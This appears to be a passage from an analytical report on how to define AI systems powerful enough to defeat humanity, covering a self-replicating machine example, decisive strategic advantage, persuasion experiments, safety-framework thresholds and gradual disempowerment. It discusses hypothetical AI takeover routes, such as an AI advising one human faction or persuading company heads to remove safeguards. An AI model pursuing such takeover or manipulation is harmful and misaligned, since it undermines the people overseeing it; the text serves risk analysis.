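Suppose a one-kilogram machine builds a copy of itself from ordinary rock each day, and every copy does the same. After n days the machines weigh 2^n kilograms. After 50 days they weigh about 1.1 trillion tonnes, roughly as much as all the roads, buildings and other objects that people have made. If nobody stops them, the machines meet any reasonable version of the impact condition.

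Suppose humanity, acting together, could destroy ten million tonnes of machines a day. People could still win if they started on day 33, when the machines weigh about 8.6 million tonnes, because the machines would lose more each day than they gained. On day 34 the machines weigh 17 million tonnes, and they grow by more each day than people can destroy. They have become prepotent, though they weigh only about as much as the steel the world produces in three days.

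The rock-eating machine needs no general intelligence. It reaches the point of no return more than two weeks before its effects are as large as humanity's, so a rule that applied only once the effects were that large would be useless against it.

### Unanimity and realistic cooperation

People would not agree overnight to fight the machines. Some governments would doubt the reports, and others would want to capture a machine for themselves. If this disagreement cut the amount people could destroy to a thousandth, or 10,000 tonnes a day, they would become unable to stop the machines on day 24 instead of day 34.

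| Case | Impact as large as humanity's? | Could everyone together stop it? | Could people stop it with realistic cooperation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | no | yes | yes |
| Fossil-fuel economy | nearly | yes, at enormous cost | not so far |
| Machines on day 20 | yes, if they continue | yes | yes |
| Machines on day 28 | yes, if they continue | yes | no |
| Machines on day 40 | yes, if they continue | no | no |

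The unanimity test usefully separates a system's power from people's disagreements. Governments adopted a treaty on climate change in 1992, and annual emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by more than half. That rise is evidence about politics and economics, not evidence that humanity would be unable to stop burning fossil fuels if everyone agreed to. Under a realistic test, many familiar things such as junk email might count as unstoppable, and the word would no longer pick out anything special about AI.

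A realistic test also requires political forecasts. In 1987 governments agreed to limit the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. Nobody could have predicted the different outcomes for the ozone layer and the climate from the chemicals alone, because the cost of substitutes and the number of companies involved also mattered.

The unanimity test is much too generous for judging danger, however, because humanity could die out while retaining, at every moment, the ability to save itself. Critch and Krueger call AI that leads to this outcome "extinctive" but not unsurvivable. They set this case aside, although they say it may be very important, partly because they suggest that prepotent systems may be deadly by default. But that reason doesn't address cases where humanity dies out before the system becomes prepotent.

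Even if all eight billion people agreed, they might not act effectively, because they would be hard to coordinate. The definition does not specify how well organised they are.

It makes sense to use both tests and compare the dates they give. Between day 24 and day 33, better cooperation could still save the people in the example. After day 33, only earlier action could have saved them. A government deciding whether to spend money on alliances or on preventing anyone from building the machine would need to know both dates.

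### Enough power to rule the world

A *decisive strategic advantage*, in Bostrom's sense, is a lead large enough to dominate the world completely, though its owner might never do so. In the online discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one participant pointed out that an actor with ultimate power could interfere very little with society, for example by preventing only murder or the destruction of civilisation. Prepotence, by contrast, requires that the system would transform the Earth.

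An actor can also transform the Earth without ruling it. The rock-eating machines, for example, leave less and less of the planet for people without governing anyone or planning to.

One participant in the same discussion suggested, as a historical example of a decisive advantage, the United States in 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs. It could perhaps have attacked Soviet cities, built more bombs while the Soviet Union was in disarray, and then dominated the world. Another doubted this, because the Soviet Union had survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. A third observed that a government would be unlikely to accept a 50 per cent chance of its own destruction for a 50 per cent chance of world domination, while an AI indifferent to risk might. So it is hard to tell, even in hindsight, whether a country had a decisive advantage, and a country that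 had one might not have known it.

The Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires were another example. In each case a few hundred men defeated an empire of millions, which suggests that neither victory was a fluke. Other participants objected that the Spaniards also had help from disease, hostages and many local allies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became known for his forecasts about AI, replied that an AI could have allies too, and that its takeover might look like a war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them, rather than a war of robots against people. I. J. Good's "ultraintelligent" machine would presumably be good at choosing such a faction, but the Spaniards chose their allies with ordinary human intelligence.

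The discussion also included an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become something like 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. That would give it ten trillion dollars a year, when the world economy produced about 80 trillion. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, noted that this would still be a modest share, and that a 1,000-fold increase would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries.

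One participant thought the requirement was too strict, because a team might only need to overpower a well-chosen part of the world, such as its largest armies, and could steal wealth instead of producing it. Christiano thought theft was less likely to succeed, because AI seemed to him better suited to production than to war, and he expected governments to seize a dominant firm's assets before the firm could seize theirs. The size of the lead a team needs therefore depends on what its rivals are willing to do as well as on how much they own.

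### Defining superintelligence by the power to defeat humanity

A treaty against superintelligence could define it as any AI system able to defeat humanity, and ban such systems. Basing the definition directly on the danger would avoid arguments about which domains count and whether a system that is weak in one domain, such as poetry, can be superintelligent.

Defining superintelligence by the size of the effect a system could have would also change what the word means. A program that could only design viruses might be able to kill everyone, and would then count as a superintelligence under the treaty. A highly capable general system might not qualify because it had no access to laboratories or weapons. The drafters would have to decide whether "able" means able with the system's present equipment or with anything it could plausibly obtain. The wider reading would be safer, since a system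 that can earn money or deceive people may soon obtain more equipment.

Nobody can test such an ability by letting a system try. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how a company might approach the problem in stages. In the highest of its three tiers for loss of control, a model is better than the most expert humans at most complex projects and can, for example, acquire resources "against active countermeasures". This comes closer to measuring power over people than a casualty count does. But the tier does not specify who is taking the countermeasures, which could be one company's security staff or every government on Earth. OpenAI describes most of these tiers as exploratory.

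Treaty inspectors would more likely rely on something they could count, such as the amount of computing used in training. SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations works this way. It identifies large training runs rather than dangerous effects, and better methods may let developers build an equally capable model with less computing. A treaty could explain its purpose in terms of the power to defeat humanity, and use a lower limit on computing to decide what inspectors should stop.

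### How much depends on society's defences

Definitions based on unstoppability or victory, like the term "overwhelming superintelligence", depend on a system's surroundings as well as its abilities. For example, CNA reports that OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber to look for flaws and sent the maintainers of the Linux kernel 304 critical findings with proposed repairs. The same model could do much less harm once those repairs are made.

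Christiano similarly thought that a sufficiently sophisticated AI might do reasonably well in an all-out war with the world of 2014, because the world was completely unprepared. He would have been surprised if that were still true by the time human-level AI looked plausible. An AI system could therefore have a decisive advantage over one generation but not the next, even if its own abilities stayed the same.

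This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a permanent label for a machine. It also gives governments a way to evade a treaty, since each could claim that its own system does not qualify because its army could stop it. One solution is to specify the defenders in advance, as OpenAI's framework does when it compares some risks with the tools available in 2021. Inspectors could then apply the same standard to every country. But the standard would become less realistic each year, and it could either overstate or understate a system's effect, because computer security might improve while hospitals and power companies came to depend on more software.

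Defences also matter much less against some systems than against others. In the example of the rock-eating machines, doubling the amount that people can destroy gives them only one extra day, because the machines double every day. Even a thousandfold improvement would give them only about ten days, so whether the machines were prepotent would depend mainly on when people noticed them. If the machines grew by ten per cent a year instead, doubling people's capacity would give them more than seven years, in which they could double it again. Whether the machines were prepotent would then depend mainly on what people did in that time.

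## Persuasion of whole populations

An AI system that could only talk might still change how people vote, spend and fight. This is partly why Bostrom includes social manipulation among the superpowers an AI might have. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that he expected AI to be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". He seems to have been right about typed conversations, in which AI systems now change people's opinions more than champion debaters do.

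However, beating a debater only settles what happens to the person in the conversation. The effect on a population also depends on how many people the system talks to, how much of the change lasts, and what opponents tell the same people:

net shift = (reach × average shift × share that persists) − shift caused by opponents

Suppose a campaign for a new airport reaches 40 per cent of a country's adults and raises their support for the airport by 5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. If 40 per cent of that increase remains a few months later, the lasting shift, averaged over all adults, is 0.40 × 5 × 0.40 = 0.8 points. Now suppose people who live near the runway reach 30 per cent of adults and move them 4 points the other way. If the same share of that movement lasts, it reduces the average shift by 0.48 points, to 0.32.

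A shift of 0.8 points is small but can matter in a close vote. If each point were worth one vote in a hundred, the shift would not have reversed Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, where about 1.9 per cent of voters would have had to switch. It would have been far more than enough to reverse the result in Florida in 2000, where 537 votes out of about six million decided the American presidency.

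Since the first three quantities multiply, doubling any of them has the same effect. A campaign with mediocre volunteers can match one with brilliant volunteers by talking to more people. The claim that a system "persuades better than an expert" is only about the average shift.

### Conversations with debaters and canvassers

The most demanding test of that claim is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 people from the survey platform Prolific and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a partner for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. Software randomly assigned each person an AI persuader, a human persuader or, for comparison,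 an AI that chatted about something non-political. The researchers did not tell people whether their partner was human.

The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the ten proposals, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift they caused (points) | Further shift by AI (points) |
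|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and looked up what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about one point, which could be due to chance.

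The AI systems won mainly because they wrote faster. They sent 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across all the groups, the number of claims strongly predicted how far people's views shifted, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

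These systems therefore seem to persuade by giving people more arguments than a human has time to type, not by finding arguments that no human could think of. It is unclear why the quantity helps. Each claim may add a little, or a long list may be more likely to include the one argument a particular person cares about. Relying on quantity is an important limitation in a mass campaign, since a poster or a thirty-second advert has no room for 37 claims. In such formats an AI might do no better than a good copywriter.

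In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity on doorsteps and streets. Compared with a non-political chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The donations show that people were not only saying they had changed their minds, although giving away part of an unexpected pound is very easy.

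An earlier study is larger but has no human opponents. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 language models talked to 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. Models instructed to supply facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be persuasive. Some people also read a 200-word message written by GPT-4o. Talking to GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points, or 41 per cent, more than reading its message did. This implies that the message alone moved people about 7 points, which is most of the effect of the conversation.

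Opinions about candidates may be harder to move than opinions about policies. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested this during the 2024 American, 2025 Canadian and 2025 Polish elections. They randomly assigned people to talk to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. A fourth experiment covered a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. The conversations had only three to five rounds, but they changed candidate preferences by more than video adverts typically do. Nature Asia's summary (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the result might not carry over to real campaigns. Knowing this could have put people on their guard, which would make the real-world effect larger, or made them listen more carefully than voters usually do, which would make it smaller.

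### How much is left later

In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the election experiments, roughly a third remained after more than a month. The 40 per cent in the airport example is therefore realistic for a month but not for a year.

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with the people who had argued with debaters, canvassers and AI systems. In the policy experiments, 2,782 of them rated the proposals again five to ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. After about four and a half months, neither AI nor canvassers had a detectable effect on donations.

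If the AI in that experiment reached 40 per cent of a population, the lasting shift would be 0.40 × 1.9 = 0.76 points. That is about the same as in the airport example, although the AI initially moved people more than twice as far.

A campaign to win one election could avoid most of the decay by talking to people in the final week. With the same reach and an effect of 12.9 points before decay, the average shift across the population would be about 5 points, enough to decide many elections. Keeping control of a country for years, however, would require the opinions to last or the system to keep renewing them.

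Repeating the conversations might help less than one would expect. Suppose that a monthly conversation moves someone 5 points and that 40 per cent of any shift survives each month. Then 2 points are left just before the second conversation, and the amount left before each later one approaches 2 + 0.8 + 0.32 + ..., or about 3.3 points. The real pattern may be more favourable to the persuader. At 40 per cent a month, about a ten-thousandth of the original shift would remain after ten months, whereas about a seventh did in the 2026 follow-up. If part of each shift is nearly permanent, repeated conversations could add up to much more. They could also add up to less, if people get bored or have already heard the best arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues leave the effect of repeated conversations for future research, and it is probably the most important thing to find out about persuasion by AI.

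### Reach, and the people who take part

All of these people had agreed to take part in a study, so the experiments measure the average shift among people whom the system has already reached. They provide almost no information about reach. Random assignment cannot fix this because it happens after people have signed up, so someone who deletes political messages unread never enters either group.

Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the 14-minute conversations in their study would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey, and that exposure tends to vary far more than persuasiveness does.

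| Campaign | Reach | Immediate shift (points) | Left later (points) | Lasting shift across the population (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport example | 40% | 5 | 2 | 0.8 |
| AI conversations, wide reach | 40% | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.76 |
| AI conversations, few willing people | 2% | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.04 |
| Weak message, nearly everyone | 80% | 1 | 0.4 | 0.32 |

The figures for reach and for the weak message are invented, and "later" does not always refer to the same length of time. Even so, a slogan that has little effect on each person can persuade more people in total than a superhumanly persuasive conversation that few people want to have.

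Talking to a whole population requires many canvassers and many people willing to talk, and AI removes the first requirement. In a country of 50 million adults, reaching 40 per cent means 20 million conversations. At 14 minutes each, these would take about 4.7 million hours, or a year of full-time work for around 3,000 canvassers. An AI system with enough computers could hold them all in an evening, provided that 20 million people were willing to spend the time.

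One way to make them willing is to pay them. Participants in the 2026 experiments earned about £12 an hour, so a 14-minute conversation cost £2.80. Using a human canvasser, at the £140 an hour the researchers paid, would have added about £33. If each point on the scale is worth one vote per hundred people, which is a generous assumption, an immediate shift of 12.9 points costs about £22 per vote, excluding computers and recruitment. If the votes have to last ten months, the cost is about £147 per vote, with a range of £85 to £700 because of uncertainty in the follow-up.

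The cost of roughly $200 a vote can't be scaled up to a whole electorate. At that rate, the more than $15 billion that went into the 2024 American election cycle would buy 75 million votes, nearly half of those cast, which no campaign can do. A campaign would run out of people willing to listen for £12 an hour long before then, many of the votes would be in places where they didn't affect the result, and the other side would be spending too.

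### Why campaigns usually achieve so little

Simon and Altay (2025) argue in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that people have overestimated how much generative AI can affect elections. Predictions of chaos in 2024 did not come true. This did not surprise Simon and Altay, because mass persuasion has a poor record whatever the tool. They cite the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, who combined 40 field experiments on American general elections with nine of their own. Kalla and Broockman's best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising had zero effect on people's choice of candidate.

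In one experiment Simon and Altay describe, researchers removed political adverts from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 American election, and found no effect on turnout or on opinions of the candidates. Commercial advertising is only slightly more effective, with a one per cent increase in spending typically raising sales by about a tenth of one per cent.

Their explanation is that many voters have supported the same party since they were young, and that their families, incomes and religions matter more to them than the latest message. When people learn something new, they adjust their views a little, and they often vote as before. People also tend to think others are easier to fool than they are themselves, which may be one reason the fear of mass persuasion is so common.

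This record of almost no persuasion can be consistent with the large shifts in the experiments with AI. Campaign messages in the field reach people who are busy, loyal to a party and already hearing from both sides. The participants in the experiments were paying attention, and were often discussing a policy on which they had no firm view.

The sceptics' case is weaker where people start the conversation themselves. Hundreds of millions of people use general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes to ask about politics, so a company that runs one already has the reach that a campaign must buy. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that suppliers could gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for. If 60 per cent of adults used one assistant and its answers kept them 3 points closer to the supplier's view, the adult population would shift by 1.8 points on average, though nobody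 knows whether 3 points is realistic. Outsiders could detect a crude bias by asking the assistant the questions that ordinary users ask, but a bias that appeared only in conversations with undecided voters would be much harder to detect.

Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, worries less about AI systems skewing election results than about a steady loss of trust in institutions. The formula could miss this loss because it counts only movement towards a chosen opinion. Someone who hears so many conflicting claims that they stop believing any of them may have an average shift of zero, even though they have changed as a citizen.

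### When opponents have the same machine

If two rival campaigns use equally persuasive systems and reach equally many people, the formula gives a net shift of zero. The whole population could be talking to superhuman persuaders without a lasting change in its average opinion. If one side had more money or better access to people's phones, it would still persuade more people.

Opponents may be able to get persuasive AI systems fairly easily. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, and sent that reply. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, matching a far larger commercial model. Using ten times more computing power in a model's initial training added only about 1.6 points. A government or party that owned the biggest model would have an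 advantage over a competent rival, but probably not an overwhelming one.

The essay *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?* argues that generative AI makes disinformation cheaper but gives bad actors no new capabilities. This is hard to defend for conversation, because the AI in the debating experiments persuaded people in a way that no human persuader there could match. Lower costs can also change who wins. If only ministries could previously afford thousands of canvassers, a cheap substitute helps small charities and protest groups as well as scammers.

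Subtracting one side's effect from the other's is a simplification, because people who hear both cases may discount both, and the first side to reach them may have an advantage. A system that set out to change what a country believes would also be competing with many people who would never think of themselves as campaigners, such as parents, priests, colleagues and old friends. They have years rather than 14 minutes, and people already trust them. In all of the 2026 experiments, the persuaders and their audiences were strangers. To count as more persuasive than humanity across a population, a system would have to outdo the people its audience knows and trusts, and so far nobody has tested a system against them.

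### Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 17 April 2026, sets levels of capability at which a model might, without extra precautions, pose a heightened risk of severe harm. One level, which the company calls exploratory, covers harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if it is manipulative enough to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes situations while people are interacting with it. The change must also reasonably result in "additional expected harm at severe scale", where "additional" means compared with a world without generative AI.

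| Quantity | What the threshold requires | Figure given |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | nothing directly, though "severe scale" implies many people or very important ones | none |
| Average shift | a "substantial" and systematic change | none |
| Persistence | nothing after the interactions end | none |
| Opposing messages | nothing | none |

The requirement of severe harm might include all four quantities indirectly, because a change of opinion that reached few people or soon wore off would rarely do such harm. But this leaves a great deal to the assessor's judgment. Two assessors could both read the threshold correctly and still disagree about the AI systems that moved people by about 13 points. One could call this effect substantial and systematic, since the AI beat the human persuaders on all ten proposals. The other could conclude that the systems are far below the threshold, since only 1.9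 points remained later and the stakes of a survey are low.

Google DeepMind does consider opposition when it chooses precautions. For models at this level, the company recommends fairly modest protection against theft, partly because it thinks society could defend itself against large-scale misuse and that the harm would develop slowly. If those defences proved weak, the recommendation would need to change.

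Google DeepMind also tests manipulation on people. In the procedure it describes (Google DeepMind, 2026), researchers record participants' attitudes and randomly assign them to a group without AI, or to explicit or non-explicit steering by a model. They then measure the participants' attitudes and behaviour again, and debrief them. A laboratory test like this can measure the average shift, but not reach or organised opposition.

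A more precise threshold would not be hard to write. For example, it could cover any model that might reach a tenth of a country's voters within a month and move them 5 points, with half of that change remaining a month later and the other side campaigning normally. Before accounting for the other side's campaign, that is a shift of 0.25 points across all voters. The numbers would be arbitrary, and Google DeepMind can fairly reply that research on severe manipulation is too new to support any specific figures. But a company knows how many people use its products, so it could at least report how many people it reaches.

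### Persuasion tools without general AI

In *Persuasion Tools*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) argued that software for persuasion could shift control over the future even if nobody built a general AI. His examples included programs that analyse which messages work, feeds that select what people read, chatbots, and "coaches" that listen to a conversation and advise one side on what to say next. These tools don't have to understand the world as well as a person does, and they can learn from millions of conversations, which no human propagandist could do.

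He expected ideologies to use these tools both to win converts and to strengthen the beliefs of existing members. Unequal access would leave the world with fewer, more powerful ideologies. Political and religious conflicts would get worse, and societies would become less able to notice dangers and agree on a response, including dangers from AI itself.

The second use is easy to overlook in experiments on changing minds. Even if a movement gains no converts, daily conversations between its members and a chatbot that agrees with them give it persistence, because their opinions no longer fade, and protection from opponents, whose arguments the chatbot can answer within seconds. In the formula, such a movement could keep nearly all of a modest shift while its rivals lost most of theirs. One reader of Kokotajlo's post suggested that the number of ideologies might stay the same while each became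 "stickier", which would still make it harder for people to reason with each other.

In the discussion that followed, Kokotajlo took the idea to an extreme. He imagined people who program a tool to convince its users that the world should contain as many paper clips as possible, and try it on themselves as a joke. It works, and they decide to keep using it so that they never change their minds. They then set out to conquer the world. The soldiers, planners and scientists are all human, and the program has no plans of its own, but it still causes humanity to serve a goal that no human would have chosen. Kokotajlo called this story very unrealistic. He thought people were much more likely to use such tools to strengthen their existing beliefs, some of which would be wrong.

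Another reader doubted that this had much to do with AI. They argued that somebody already has an incentive to promote whatever ideas people find most attractive, so those ideas are probably widespread already. By this argument, a campaign for paper clips would do badly, because other campaigns would offer people things they like more. Kokotajlo agreed about the paper clips, but replied that technology might change which ideas are attractive faster than people could adapt.

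Evidence since 2020 supports only part of Kokotajlo's case. Chatbots have become good persuaders, and hundreds of millions of people talk to them. He also expected persuasion tools to improve greatly by learning which approach works on which kind of person, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that information about the individual added only 0.43 points on average. Their method of choosing the most promising reply, trained on more than 56,000 conversations, added 2.3 points to freely available models and about 0.6 to commercial ones. These gains are useful for a campaign but far from mind control. Kokotajlo expected gradual progress and better defences, and gave only a 5 per cent chance that persuasion tools would prove a more important problem than making AI systems safe.

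### Persuading a few people who matter

A system might not need to persuade a whole population. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that the first and most obvious targets are the heads of AI companies. It considers them unusually easy to persuade, because people who expect AI to turn out well are more likely to rise to such jobs, and because everyone is biased in favour of things they helped to make. The essay bases this on a judgement of character, not an experiment. But the systems would certainly have no trouble reaching these people, who can talk to them all day.

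The formula is of little use for estimating how likely one executive is to remove a safeguard, because that cannot be inferred from an average shift of 13 points among strangers on a survey platform. A chief executive has lawyers, rivals and a board, and has more to lose from a bad decision than a survey participant does from changing a rating.

Requiring several people to agree is a partial defence. Suppose a company can remove a safeguard only if at least three of its five directors vote for it, and the system has a 20 per cent chance of persuading each of them. If the directors decide independently, the system has about a 6 per cent chance of winning the vote. If all five rely on the same assistant for advice, the same argument may persuade them all, and the chance could be close to 20 per cent.

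## Control of economic and institutional outcomes

A company's directors may also hand decisions to an AI system without anyone persuading them, because the system does the work more cheaply than their staff. If enough companies and ministries do the same, people could lose much of their influence without any conflict. Whether they have lost it at a given moment depends on what "control" means, and writers use the word for at least four different quantities.

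### Four meanings of control

*Task share* is the proportion of work that AI performs. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI and economic growth, counts the cognitive tasks that AI could readily perform and weights them by their economic value in 2022. This weighting can greatly change the result. If AI does nine of a firm's ten tasks but the tenth produces 95 per cent of the value, AI's share is 90 per cent by number of tasks and 5 per cent by value. Davidson's measure also includes tasks that AI could perform but that firms may not let it perform for years.

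*Income share* is the proportion of income that AI receives or directs. AI systems cannot legally own property, so for now they receive no income. A program that manages a pension fund can still direct billions of other people's money, and the trading program described earlier would do the same for its hedge fund's owner.

*Unreviewed decisions* take effect without a person judging them, and a decision can be unreviewed even if someone signed it. A clerk who approves 400 recommendations an hour has nine seconds for each. If the clerk never rejects one, the AI system may be excellent or the clerk may have stopped reading. An employer could test whether the clerk is reviewing the recommendations by inserting deliberate errors and counting how many the clerk catches.

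*Withdrawal cost* is what people would lose by overriding the AI or ceasing to use it. The OpenAI researchers who would have given up 40 per cent of their team to keep their coding agents were estimating this cost. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses the same idea to define its "Automated Coder" milestone, which an AI company reaches when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In early 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, moved his median forecast for the milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

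### A warehouse and a hospital

Imagine a warehouse and a hospital that each produce £100 million of services a year. In the warehouse, AI makes 90 per cent of the decisions, such as which shelf, box and van to use, and nobody reviews them. If the staff took over, the warehouse would lose 1 per cent of its output. In the hospital, AI makes 30 per cent of the decisions, but it reads the scans and schedules the operating theatres. The hospital has dismissed the people who used to do this work, so without the AI it would treat 40 per cent fewer patients.

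By share of tasks, the warehouse depends on AI three times as much as the hospital does. But the warehouse's directors would switch the system off if it did more than £1 million of harm a year, while the hospital's directors would lose money by switching theirs off unless the harm exceeded £40 million. The hospital's supplier could therefore raise its price by tens of millions of pounds. A high withdrawal cost gives power to whoever controls the AI, which may be another company rather than the AI itself.

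The loss would be smaller if the hospital could rebuild its old departments. If rebuilding took six months, withdrawing the AI would cost a one-off £20 million. If the AI wasted £5 million a year, withdrawing it would pay for itself after four years, but a director who has to balance this year's budget might never do it.

Competition can make even a small withdrawal cost hard to bear. If the warehouse's profit is 2 per cent of its revenue and its other costs stay the same, losing 1 per cent of its revenue halves the profit. Its rivals could also undercut it. If every warehouse withdrew together, they could all raise their prices slightly without losing customers to each other. But one warehouse could probably hire enough temporary clerks to replace its AI, while all the warehouses in the country could not do so on the same day. An estimate of withdrawal cost therefore has to specify who is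 withdrawing and how much time they have.

### What the figures for 2026 count

Surveys of AI use in business mostly measure something close to task share. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the proportion of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. This figure counts a florist who uses a chatbot to write adverts the same as a bank that uses AI to approve loans, so it does not show even how much of the work AI does.

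*The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above a billion dollars were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. This may mean that many companies could still stop using AI without losing much. But the evidence is weak, because a company can come to depend on a tool that never raises its profits, especially if its competitors have the same tool.

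Figures from inside AI companies are more detailed. In a post on the pace of AI development (2026), Anthropic estimated that its Claude models "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. In June, Anthropic had reported that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its software in May. The August figure is much lower because leading work is more demanding than writing code for it, so the two figures cannot form a single trend.

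People supervised the work that Claude led, so neither figure measures unreviewed decisions, though a company could report how often its supervisors changed something. The figures also do not measure how much slower Anthropic's research would be without Claude. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26 per cent.

### Losing influence without a takeover

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence over society even if no AI system tries to seize power. A conference version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, explains that machines would only have to become more competitive than people in almost every role, including work, decision making, art and companionship. Machines could reach that point through many small improvements.

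The paper's argument starts with why institutions have served people so far. Firms pay wages because they need workers, and those workers then buy what other firms make. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, and they can refuse to do so. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, says that democracy spread through competitive pressure rather than moral enlightenment, because countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power built better armies. Culture has also depended on people, since a belief that killed its followers or stopped them from working would soon die out.

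Suppose AI takes over most of this work. A government that gets 60 per cent of its revenue from taxes on wages has to take a general strike seriously. If wages provide only 5 per cent and automated firms provide the rest, a strike costs it much less, and a government with automated police need not worry that officers will refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues draw a historical parallel with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and therefore depend less on their citizens' work. In culture, AI could produce most of what people read and watch, and ideas that harm people could survive because spreading them would no longer require human labour.

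A loss in one system makes losses in the others more likely. People who have lost their wages have less money for campaigns and lawyers, so laws may come to favour automated firms, which could reduce people's incomes further. People who spend their days with AI companions may come to believe that it is wise to hand more decisions to AI systems, or even that these systems deserve to own property. Anyone who resists these changes has to compete with firms and countries that accept them.

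Humans begin to lose control over economic and institutional outcomes as AI systems do a growing share of tasks, which need not do any harm by itself. The process becomes hard to reverse as people forget how to do the work and withdrawing the AI systems becomes more disruptive. Kulveit and colleagues expect the eventual loss of control to be effectively permanent.

### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

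Davidson raises the most detailed objections in his rough notes, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He agrees that people may stop earning wages, but argues that they would still own the companies, land and computers, so if AI systems received no wages, all income would go to the human owners. An economy that now pays 60 per cent of its income to workers and 40 per cent to owners, for example, would pay 100 per cent to owners after full automation. People as a group would receive the same share as before, although most of them might get nothing. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition among copies could keep those wages low, and governments could tax them at more than half.

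Davidson therefore expects power to concentrate among a few people rather than pass from everyone to AI. He guesses that all people losing power despite well-aligned AI (AI that does what its users want) is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

In response, one of the paper's authors argued that income can belong to people in name only. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King has almost no say in how much it collects or how the money is spent. Property also depends on a state that enforces ownership. Someone who lives entirely on investments could lose everything at once, whereas a worker who loses their savings can earn more.

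A participant in the same discussion thought the English monarchy was a counterexample, because its loss of power looks more like an ordinary AI takeover than a gradual drift that nobody noticed. Charles I was beheaded after a war with Parliament, James II lost his throne in a revolution, and later kings gave way partly because they knew what could happen to them. This is a good objection to the comparison, but it doesn't address the argument that legal ownership may bring little control.

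The disagreement about culture is similar. Davidson thinks people with money will keep control of culture because they choose what to buy. He expects those who waste their lives on addictive entertainment to lose status, and others to copy the people who are flourishing. The author who replied to him objected that culture largely determines what people want, so whoever produces most of it can change what they choose to buy. The author gave the example of anonymous accounts run by people with very little money that influence the opinions of billionaires. Davidson answered that people would own the AI systems producing the culture. Another participant suggested that even a small amount of well-made pro-human content could compete, since there is a limit to how engaging anything can be.

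Governments are the hardest case for Kulveit and colleagues. Davidson asks how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would lose power if they had truthful, superintelligent advisers, since they could presumably see the danger coming and agree to prevent it. The reply was that the person nominally in charge of a large organisation often serves it more than they control it. If a government's AI systems served the institution as a whole, officials might end up approving whatever the systems decided. If the systems served the president personally, the republic would become a dictatorship, and other parts of the state would probably resist.

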